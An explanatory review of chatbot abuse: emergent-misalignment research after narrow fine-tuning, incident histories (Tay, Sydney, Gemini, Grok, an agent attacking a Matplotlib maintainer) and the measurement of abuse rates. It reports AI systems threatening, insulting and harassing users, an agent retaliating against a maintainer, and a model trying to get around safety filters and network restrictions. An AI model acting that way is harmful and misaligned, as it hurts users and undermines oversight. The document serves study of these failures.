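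Some evidence also suggests that the narrow alternative is hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the bad data just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on personas, argues that training on insecure code could not plausibly create malicious answers about medicine, politics and dinner invitations from nothing. It concludes that the routes to those answers already exist in the model. On its account, fine-tuning makes them accessible by moving the model along a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait. Developers can also monitor that direction as a safeguard.

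### Rival explanations

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2026) argue that misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts and fades as prompts become less similar, rather than coming from a switch to an evil character. Before any harmful training, they used the model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 real user prompts was from the centre of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were.

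The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. The researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result, so these figures look stronger than they would for individual prompts. The relationship also appeared in many other layers.

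The form of the training data mattered too. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and turned insecure code into conversations about code. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. If misalignment depended only on what the data implied about the writer's character, both versions should have produced similar amounts. The distance account does predict the difference, because most of the test questions resemble requests for advice.

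The researchers also found no single direction for misalignment. The directions they extracted from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but the one from a model trained on insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

In their most direct test of the persona account, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt instructing them to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, evil decreased with distance from the training data in all four cases. In the prompted models, the average correlation between evil and distance was only −0.08. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

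Results for individual models varied widely around that average. The correlation with the evil prompt was +0.69 for Gemma 3 but −0.66 for Olmo 3.1, where it was almost the same as the −0.65 for the fine-tuned version. Even if fine-tuning does work through a character, a difference between the two methods would be unsurprising, because a system prompt assigns the character to every conversation, while fine-tuning could attach it mainly to conversations like those in the training data. The distance results count strongly against a complete switch of personality, but they fit a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

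Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They asked versions of four models to play 100 different people and answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The answers also varied more when the researchers repeated a question to the same character.

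Much of the damage came from fine-tuning of any kind. The consistency of the answers fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente say the loss of nuance may accompany a shift towards a darker character. If it does, it might help explain why the misaligned models sound so much like cartoon villains.

Nadaf compares the persona account with one in which bad behaviour spreads by accident, because the internal changes that help a model give bad advice also happen to affect its other behaviour. Nadaf had one model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, read identical answers after the speaker was described as either reckless or cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions for recklessness. These were similar in all four subject areas tested, although the model had not yet had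 any harmful training.

Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the drop to zero does not show that only the broad misbehaviour depends on these directions.

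About 82% of this recklessness structure lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style. A model could therefore become reckless without much change in how it writes, which is another reason not to treat a misalignment score as a measure of tone. In Nadaf's own results, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the supposedly harmless security-course version.

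On balance, the evidence favours a modest form of the persona explanation. Villainous and sarcastic features exist in the model before fine-tuning, become more active during it, and can cause some of the resulting behaviour. How far that behaviour spreads depends on the form of the training data and how closely a new question resembles it.

### Insults that nobody requested

The most direct evidence of unprompted insults comes from a model that had not yet been trained on the bad advice. For internal tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults. When Wang and colleagues gave it the 44 test questions, 7% of its answers were misaligned. About half of those recommended suicide in response to questions about how to deal with a personal problem. Most of the rest were unrequested lists of insults and reckless instructions.

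The researchers think this behaviour probably spread from the training to comply, in which the model learned to supply insults on request. It then began to supply them without being asked. They don't say how many answers contained insults, or whether the insults were aimed at the user.

Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised this version's misalignment rate to as much as three times its original level, and the bad answers were still mostly of the same kinds. Earlier experiments with harmless fine-tuning had made chat models more willing to fulfil harmful requests, whereas here it strengthened the model's existing tendency to give harmful answers without being asked for them. Wang and colleagues did not investigate whether other models with a slight tendency of this kind would react the same way.

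## What caused the best-known cases of abusive chatbots?

Most of the famous cases can be traced to what a company told its chatbot to do or let users do to it. xAI instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, and Microsoft let strangers influence what Tay wrote. Gemini's abusive message to a student in 2024 is the clearest case with no known trigger. Nearly all the explanations come from the developers, and outsiders could check only parts of them.

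### Tay, 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, two years before the first GPT model. The company designed it to write like a 19-year-old American girl and to learn from the people who talked to it. Some users sent it racist and sexist slogans, and Tay began posting similar messages to others. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

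Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but its public account did not describe the vulnerability. Many of the inflammatory tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat what they said. Repeating text requires no learning, and it is still unclear whether Microsoft had built in the function or Tay had picked it up. Other tweets were not copied from users. For example, when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

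Microsoft had expected some trouble, since Tay gave canned answers about certain sensitive subjects. Xiaoice, Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, had apparently held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. That suggests Tay's users contributed a great deal to its abusive behavior, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

### Sydney, 2023

Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot kept using its internal code name, "Sydney". On 9 February a user, Marvin von Hagen, published the chatbot's hidden instructions. When he asked Bing five days later what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat. It also told him, "my rules are more important than not harming you". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and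 ruin him, and accused an Associated Press reporter of committing a murder in the 1990s.

Microsoft said that long chats could confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company had not intended. Ten days after the launch, it limited each conversation to five turns. Long chats may well explain the best-known transcript, a two-hour conversation in which Sydney declared its love for the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose and insisted that he didn't love his wife. They are a poorer explanation for the threat to von Hagen, which came after he asked about himself and Sydney searched the web. The search had put a story about a chatbot and the man who leaked its secrets into the context, and a threat is a fairly predictable way to continue that story.

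In November 2022 someone posted an exchange with a test version of Sydney to Microsoft's support forum. When the user said they wanted to report its behaviour, the chatbot replied that they were "alone and powerless". If the exchange is genuine, Microsoft had a report of abuse 11 weeks before the launch. In the posted exchange the user was complaining about the chatbot rather than insulting it, so this is closer to unprompted abuse than most of the later examples, but nobody knows what came earlier in the conversation.

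Microsoft never published enough about the model's training to show how much of the problem came from long conversations and how much from weak alignment training. Limiting the number of turns didn't show this either, because Microsoft also changed the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to end the conversation whenever it disagreed with the user. Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 turns.

In August 2024, after the original Sydney product had ended, a user got the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, to write a rant about Roose in Sydney's voice. The model had presumably learned the character from coverage of the incident.

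### Gemini's message to a student, 2024

In November 2024, a postgraduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of older people. After a long series of ordinary questions, Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. Google called the answer nonsensical, said it broke the company's policies and promised to prevent similar answers.

"Nonsensical" is an odd description of a fluent message addressed to one person. Google did not publish a technical cause. The conversation was long and included dark subjects such as the abuse of elderly people, but homework questions about abuse do not normally lead a chatbot to abuse the student. The transcript he shared contains no insult, hostile persona or request for abuse, so the message counts as unprompted.

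### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on Musk's social network X can bring it into a public thread by typing "@grok" in a post. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it then replies in public, and the text it reads can include arguments between strangers. From its launch in 2023, xAI described Grok as having "a rebellious streak".

The abusive posts of July 2025 followed several changes in quick succession. Times in the table are in Pacific time.

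| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has significantly improved Grok |
| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds a line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published system prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | An update to other software brings back a set of old instructions |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok on X after a day of abusive posts |
| 9 July | xAI releases the next model, Grok 4 |
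| 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. It attacked the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, in obscene language. A Turkish court ordered the authorities to block access to Grok after it produced offensive posts about President Erdoğan and his late mother. Users also got it to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota.

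Users requested the abusive posts about Stancil, but other cases are harder to classify. When one user asked who a woman in a photo was, Grok gave the wrong name, called her a radical leftist and drew attention to the surname. The name belonged to a troll account with an unrelated photo, which had posted inflammatory statements and had apparently interacted with Grok in another thread. Someone had therefore baited Grok, though not necessarily the user who asked about the photo. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the antisemitic replies came without any prompting. It seems right that nobody had asked for antisemitism, but the surrounding threads may not have been civil, which is hard to check because X deleted many of the posts.

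#### The instructions that xAI blamed

xAI said that the update of 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok received. They were active for 16 hours. After testing, xAI blamed three of them in particular. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The third, as quoted by Engadget, was: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

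xAI told Grok to match users' tone. If several people on X were jeering at a beginner's flat sourdough and one of them asked Grok for its opinion, a human-sounding reply that matched the thread's tone and made no effort to avoid offence would probably be another jeer. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

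Grok's posts about Polish politics fit this explanation quite well. It abused Tusk in terms his right-wing opponents use, but it also attacked those opponents and accused a former prime minister from their party of getting rich on EU funds. A chatbot that adopts each user's leanings would abuse both sides. A simple shift to the right would not explain the attacks on the right-wing party.

In its old instructions, xAI explicitly told Grok to match the other speakers, whereas ChatGPT had no such instruction in Tantucci and Culpeper's parking disputes. Grok was also replying to real people under its own name.

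#### How far the explanation can be checked

xAI said it had identified the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers change. It did not publish the results. These would be useful because instructions can interact. Suppose Grok gave abusive replies to 20% of test posts with the full set, 3% without the line about tone and 4% without the line about offending people. Removing either line would prevent most of the abuse, so both would deserve the blame, yet neither might have caused much trouble alone.

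The published prompts support only part of this account. xAI began publishing them in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from that month, found that the prompts described Grok as "extremely skeptical". The same phrase appears in the old instructions that returned in July, so some of that text is documented as early as May.

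The line about offending people is missing from the history of the published prompts, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. This doesn't contradict xAI, because the line could date from before May or from instructions that the company never published. But it means that outsiders have only xAI's word for where the line came from, and that the published prompts were not a complete record of what Grok received.

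Another possible cause is a line added on 6 July, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. Fortune (2025) linked that round of changes, which also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, to a rightward shift in its answers. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims after the abusive posts, although it is not among the three lines the company blamed.

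Removing the permission may only have been a precaution. The Decoder reports that Grok 4's instructions soon contained a similar one, which suggests that xAI did not consider it the main problem. Its return is not a reliable test of whether it caused the abuse, however, because the model and some of the safeguards had also changed. In a statement quoted by CBS News, xAI said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

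xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is plausible as an account of what changed on 7 July, since new instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour within minutes. It is less convincing as an account of why the posts were so extreme. None of the restored instructions mentioned Hitler or Jewish people, and some told Grok to be neutral and seek the truth. A model with stronger alignment training might have responded to the same instructions with sarcasm and stopped there. Musk came close to conceding this on 9 July when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

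The data xAI used to train the model is also unknown. PolitiFact reports that Musk had asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training, and that many of the replies were false. There is no evidence that these replies affected the 8 July posts, which came from Grok 3. But without access to the training data, nobody outside the company can rule out that the replies or similar material contributed.

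Grok's own posts don't help settle the cause. It later posted that it had been an "unwitting echo for extremist posts", which agrees with xAI's explanation, but by then that explanation was public and Grok could have been repeating it.

The name "MechaHitler" came back for a different reason. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about its predecessor and gave that name. Willison (2025) found that xAI responded by telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Bing's chatbot had gone wrong in much the same way when it searched for von Hagen, read about itself and continued the story.

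### Insults on request in 2026

In March 2026, Grok again produced many abusive posts, this time because users asked for them. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, describes a trend on X of asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. A Sky News analysis found profane, racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also wrongly blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts*, it mentioned the 1958 Munich air disaster when asked for a vulgar attack on Manchester United.

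The users' requests explain why Grok was rude, but only partly explain what it wrote. Users asked for hostility, but as far as the published reports show, they did not ask Grok to mention the disasters. A rude joke about a football club could have been about its defending instead. The false claim about Hillsborough is also worse than an insult, because a 2016 inquest had cleared the fans.

On 9 March, members of the British parliament questioned an X executive about the posts (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). The next day, a user asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast" of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok answered with expletives about the minister and her work, then offered to write something more extreme or pick another target, according to Reuters.

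Chatbots often end an answer by offering more, so this unrequested offer probably reflects a habit of being helpful rather than a particular tendency to insult. Here, though, it encouraged the user to continue the abuse.

Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult on 20 March. The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026) reports that the complaint was against persons unknown, because the user could be identified only by a screen name. She also asked prosecutors to assess whether X was responsible for failing to block the post, according to *Musk loves Grok's "roasts." Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* (2026). Prosecutors in Bern have since opened an investigation, Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint* reports.

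These incidents look like the result of a product choice. In July 2025, xAI called the abuse a mistake and disabled the bot within a day. In March 2026, many of the posts disappeared, but LBC found no announcement of any change to how Grok handled requests to be vulgar. The roast of Keller-Sutter came two days after Sky News published its analysis and a day after the hearing in parliament, so the company had notice of the problem. Two days is a short time to change a safeguard, and no public document records a decision to allow such posts. Still, rude answers had been part of Grok's appeal from the beginning. An X employee shared an early example in which Grok gave a vulgar answer, as the user had requested, about when to listen to Christmas music.

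Bad Rudi, one of the animated characters that xAI added to Grok in July 2025, is a clearer example of a product choice. The character is a red panda that frequently insults the user. xAI deliberately made it hostile and sold it as entertainment. The company toned the character down after users objected, which suggests that choosing a rude character does not mean accepting every insult it produces.

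### An agent's attack on a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision) submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and speculating about his insecurities.

Someone who claimed to run the agent later said anonymously that they had not ordered the attack. They also released the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to have strong opinions and not to back down. If that account is true, the operator induced the hostility in general terms and left the agent to find a target. But nobody has independently confirmed how closely the operator was directing the agent, so the case is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone. The rejection was an ordinary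 decision about code, not a provocation comparable to a stream of insults.

### The cases by cause

| Most likely cause | Case | Type of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from users | Tay | Partly requested, partly taught by hostile users |
| Long conversations, according to Microsoft | Sydney | Mostly induced by context, with some replies close to unprompted |
| Operator instructions | Grok in July 2025 | Induced by instructions and hostile threads, and sometimes requested |
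| Operator instructions, if the operator's account is true | The Matplotlib agent | Induced by an assigned persona |
| Product choice | Grok's vulgar posts in 2026 | Requested |
| Product choice | Bad Rudi | Induced by an assigned persona |
| Unexplained | Gemini | Unprompted |

Several cases could fit more than one row. Grok's July posts depended on hostile users as well as bad instructions, and xAI had chosen to put the chatbot into public arguments. Sydney's training and web searches probably contributed to its behaviour, along with the length of the chats.

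The causes also differ in how easily a company can fix them. xAI could delete the old instructions once it found them. Google faced a harder problem with Gemini, because engineers have little to test after a single strange answer unless they can reproduce it.

### Would a more capable model have avoided them?

A more capable model would have made fewer mistakes, but it probably would still have produced most of the abuse. It would be less likely to label a photo with the wrong name or to insist, as Sydney did to one user, that the year was still 2022. Avoiding such errors would remove some causes of arguments with users.

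Sydney is the best evidence that a more capable model does not guarantee a better-behaved chatbot. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one ChatGPT used at the time, yet critics found it more argumentative than ChatGPT. The two products also differed in their training and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the stronger model caused the hostility.

Tay is too different from modern chatbots to compare directly. A crowd of trolls could not normally retrain a current assistant in an afternoon, although they could still influence its replies through the context. Preventing a repeat of Tay depends mainly on design decisions about what the chatbot learns from and whether it refuses to repeat abuse.

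Greater capability could have made Grok's behavior worse, because its old instructions told it to detect and reflect the tone of a thread, and a more capable model would do that more accurately. By March 2026, xAI had replaced Grok 3 with several newer versions, and Grok still wrote insults when users requested them. A request for a vulgar roast is easy to understand, so the outcome depends on whether the developer has trained or instructed the model to refuse.

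Nobody has published a controlled rerun of these incidents, but rerunning Grok's would be fairly easy. xAI has released the text of the restored instructions, so researchers could give them to current models from several companies, along with hostile and civil threads, then remove one line at a time and count the abusive replies. The test could not reproduce 8 July exactly, because the deleted posts and the rest of Grok's original context are missing, but it would show whether an instruction to match the user's tone makes other models abusive as easily.

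## How often do deployed models turn abusive?

Unprompted abuse from the leading assistants is probably rare, but the best public figures don't show how rare. In *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an automatic filter flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies in a large collection of real chats. That figure covers toxic content of any kind, including text the user asked for, so the share of replies that insult a civil user is almost certainly far smaller. Developers' tests don't measure that share either, because most of them use requests that are harmful or deliberately difficult.

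### Why incidents give no rate

Calculating how often a model turns abusive requires the number of abusive replies and the total number of replies. A news story gives one abusive reply but no total. Gemini's message to the Michigan student shows that such a reply was possible, but not whether such replies occur once in a million or once in 100 billion.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much the total matters. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assume that each user gets 20 replies a week, and that one reply in ten million is abusive:

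1.2 billion × 20 ÷ 10 million = 2,400 abusive replies a week

Only the number of users comes from OpenAI. If the true rate were one in a billion, there would be 24 abusive replies a week, and if it were one in a million, 24,000. Even a very reliable chatbot could therefore produce thousands of abusive replies a week.

Counting the screenshots in circulation doesn't give the rate either. If one in 1,000 people who received those 2,400 replies posted a screenshot, two or three would appear each week. The same number would appear if abuse were ten times as common and people were a tenth as likely to post it.

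A sudden rise in complaints is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described unexpected swearing in casual chats. OpenAI may have changed something, but complaints can also rise because more people use the product. Yan and colleagues cite more than 700 million weekly users for mid-2025. If that number grew to 1.2 billion, there would be about 70% more incidents even if the rate per user stayed the same.

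A single overall rate would also mix hostile conversations with civil ones. According to TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, the company Searchable found that 33% of US users in an opt-in panel had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. Suppose 1% of all messages are hostile, and an assistant insults the user in reply to one in 100,000 hostile messages but only one in ten million civil ones. In a billion messages, about 100 hostile messages and 99 civil ones would get an insult in reply, so the hostile 1% would account for half of the insults. The overall rate would be about one in five million, which is about twice the rate for civil messages and a fiftieth of the rate for hostile ones.

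Estimating such low rates takes a very large sample. Researchers would need to sample 30 million civil messages at random and find no abusive replies to conclude, by a rule of thumb, that the rate was below one in ten million. WildChat, the largest public log that Yan and colleagues list, has about 5.2 million exchanges.

### What public conversation logs contain

The older figures come from two chat logs from 2023 and 2024, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models on a public site where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT by people who got free access in return for letting researchers keep the logs.

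ShareChat is newer and covers five commercial products. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for links users had created to share their chats, and collected 142,808 conversations dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They checked each user message and reply with both OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify. The table shows the percentage that each filter flagged.

| Log or product | User messages, OpenAI filter | Replies, OpenAI filter | User messages, Detoxify | Replies, Detoxify |
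|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% | – | – |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% | – | – |
| ShareChat, all products | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Grok | 4.0% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The lower figures for ShareChat don't show that chatbots became more civil. Yan and colleagues think toxicity is lower because people choose which chats to share. That choice could have the opposite effect on abuse in particular, since a shocking reply is a good reason to share a chat. OpenAI may also have changed its filter between the two studies.

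Whether users or models appear more toxic depends on the filter. OpenAI's filter flagged replies more often than user messages on four of the five products, while Detoxify flagged user messages more often on four of the five. Yan and colleagues suggest that the filters suit different kinds of text. Following the WildChat study, they counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a much lower threshold than the 0.5 that researchers commonly use with Perspective.

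Some of these figures, such as Claude's 6.4%, mean little. ShareChat has only 946 conversations with Claude. By a rough count, Detoxify flagged about 240 of Claude's replies, and these came from only about 45 conversations, with about five in each. A few people who shared long chats on an explicit subject could have produced that figure. Detoxify's separate scores fit this explanation, because the average obscenity score in the Claude chats, including users' messages, was more than twice the average insult score.

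Grok had the highest share of replies flagged by OpenAI's filter and the second highest share flagged by Detoxify. But these chats come from Grok's own website, not from the public threads on X where it posted its best-known abuse. The Grok sample also starts in December 2024, more than a year after the ChatGPT sample, so the comparison partly reflects when people were chatting.

Across all the products, the replies scored slightly higher on average than the users' messages for obscenity (0.0136 against 0.0113) but lower for insults (0.0079 against 0.0108) and threats (0.0006 against 0.0019). This suggests that much of what the filters flagged in the replies was sexual or coarse material. Some of it may still have been insulting, and both filters are likely to miss polite, sarcastic insults.

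Yan and colleagues also conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies. They averaged the toxicity scores on each side of every conversation and found a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.66 between the two sides, depending on the product and the filter. Their conclusion may well be right, but requests for obscene stories would produce the same pattern without any hostility on either side. Rank correlations also count tiny differences between harmless chats, which make up most of the data. For ChatGPT, the ordinary correlation on Detoxify's scores was only 0.30, compared with a rank correlation of 0.66.

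Researchers could learn much more from this log by reading the replies. It contains about 650,000, of which OpenAI's filter flagged roughly 21,000. If researchers read a random 1,000 of the flagged replies and found no unprompted insults, they could conclude with 95% confidence that such insults made up less than 0.3% of the flagged replies, or about one in 10,000 of all replies. They would have to sample the unflagged replies separately to look for implied insults. The result would apply only to chats that people chose to share, but it would be based on a count of unprompted insults rather than of everything the filter flagged.

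### When the labeller reacts to "you"

Reading chatbot conversations is slow, so researchers are likely to have a language model check them for abuse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Vance (2026) found that language models that label comments tend to treat second-person address as toxic. Chatbots address their users as "you" all the time, so this bias could inflate estimates of how often they turn abusive.

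Vance studied patterns in online discussions, such as whether comments get more toxic deeper in a thread. The pattern that a model's labels show is the pattern in human labels multiplied by

true-positive rate − false-positive rate

plus two terms for errors that vary with a comment's place in the conversation. Suppose a labeller catches 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, wherever they appear. A real difference of 5 percentage points then shrinks to 3, but it keeps its direction. If the errors are more common in some places than others, the labeller can create a difference or reverse one. A labeller that agrees better with people overall can therefore still report the wrong pattern.

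The same problem could distort a comparison of chatbots. For example, one chatbot might use "you" in 80% of its replies and another in 40%, with neither ever insulting anyone. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of replies containing "you" and 0.1% of the rest, the measured abuse rates will be 0.82% and 0.46%, and the first chatbot may look almost twice as abusive as the second.

Even without this bias, false alarms would far outnumber real cases, as they can with Perspective when toxic text is rare. If one reply in ten million is abusive, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real case, so people would have to check the replies it flagged.

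### What the 2026 system cards measure

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Most of the percentages in these cards don't measure how often the model abuses ordinary users.

The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations based on examples from real use that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. It measures how often the new model avoids replies that OpenAI's policies forbid. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the safety evaluations. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

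Suppose an old model fails in one conversation in 100,000, and its developer collects 1,000 of those failures as a test. A new model that fails on 100 of them has an error rate of 10% on the test, but if it makes no new kinds of mistake, its error rate in ordinary use is about one in a million. The test is still useful for comparing the two models.

OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products, so the deployed system may do better. In a separate test of forbidden requests that combined text and images, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Users can find such caveats demeaning even though they aren't insults, and they can appear in reply to a civil question.

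Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model helped with clearly harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages combined. Without a system prompt, 3.66% of its replies helped with the harm. On the Claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt, the rate fell to 1.46%. Each test was a single harmful request, so any abuse in those replies would be abuse that the user requested.

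The overall figure combines all 16 areas, so it is weak evidence about harassment. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 did slightly worse than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs and disordered eating. According to the card, failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play, a weakness that matters for requested abuse.

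Anthropic's evidence on tone is more relevant to unprompted hostility. Employees who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that its tone was condescending, especially in earlier versions. The company also had other models probe it in about 3,200 simulated sessions and score its behaviour. Opus 5 did better than Claude Mythos 5 on most measures, but not on condescension.

Neither finding shows how often deployed models turn abusive. The employees' complaints were informal, and Anthropic cautions that the simulated scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

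Developers can measure how often their models turn abusive. Anthropic monitors its internal use of Claude and reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored replies. A similar check for insults, with people reviewing the flagged cases, would give both the number of insulting replies and the total monitored. But Anthropic's employees are not typical users, so a figure for the public would need a sample of customers' conversations.

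### Audits in several languages

A model can have a high average across several languages and still do badly in one of them. If Anthropic had used the same number of prompts in each of its seven languages, an average of 96.34% could mean that a model scored about 98% in six and only 86% in the seventh. These per-language scores are hypothetical, but independent testers have found large gaps between languages in other models.

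*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested how five models replied to toxic messages in Singlish (a local variety of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and compared the results with English. Most of the models gave few hateful replies, and they did best in English. But Mistral gave hateful replies to 9.74% of the toxic messages in Malay and 7.86% in Tamil. SeaLLM did worse still, even though it was built for Southeast Asian languages, with hateful reply rates of 7.46% in Chinese, 8.82% in Singlish and 14.64% in Tamil.

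When the researchers put two examples of hateful dialogue before the message, the rates rose for every model in every language. Qwen had the lowest rates overall. All the figures measure abuse prompted by the context, and a hateful reply may have agreed with the user about some group instead of attacking the user. Civil messages in Tamil would probably have produced far less abuse.

### Swearing while stuck

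TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that the analyst firm Vals checked 102 models for swearing as they worked on tasks. Eighty-eight never swore. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore in more than 8% of its transcripts. Models trained after July 2026 swore more often than earlier ones.

Nearly all of the swearing appeared in the models' written reasoning, not their answers. Attempts that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that developers now train models on harder tasks, where the models get stuck more often and fall back on the frustrated language in their training data.

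Vals counted one common expletive and its variants, along with a few milder outbursts. Most of this is probably profanity rather than abuse. The 8% is a share of whole transcripts, which can be very long, so the share of individual messages would be lower. The count is a poor measure of abuse, but it shows that models can use coarse language during ordinary work without any user requesting it.

### Personas and companion apps

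What counts as normal output for a model depends on the persona it is assigned. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models imitate real social media users, and counted a post as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.6. Toxic posts appeared once the researchers showed the models some of the user's own comments. Gemini models then wrote toxic posts more often than the people they were imitating. The instruction to imitate someone may lead to caricature, since a model shown ten angry posts has little other information about the person.

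Companion apps, in which people talk to an artificial friend or partner, also rely on personas. Their users may want teasing or jealousy, and their conversations may be longer and more personal than a typical request to a general assistant. ShareChat covers only general assistants and a search product, so its figures can't be applied to companion apps. A fair audit would test each character separately, because an app-wide average would hide one abusive character among 99 gentle ones.

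### Rates by setting

Most of these numbers are comparable only within their own study. Claude's 1.46%, for example, is a failure rate on harmful requests, while Grok's 6.3% is the share of replies in shared chats that were flagged, so the two figures don't show that Grok is four times as abusive as Claude.

| Setting | Figure | What it counts | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, civil message | No rate in these logs or tests | Unprompted insults to the user | None |
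| Ordinary use, 2023–24 logs | 4.12% and 5.18% of replies | Toxic content of any kind | With each other, cautiously |
| Ordinary use, shared chats (Yan and colleagues) | 1.8% to 6.3% of replies, by product | Toxic content of any kind, by OpenAI's filter | Between products, cautiously |
| Work on tasks (TechSpot, on Vals) | 0% to just over 8% of transcripts | Swearing, mostly in hidden reasoning | Between the models Vals tested |
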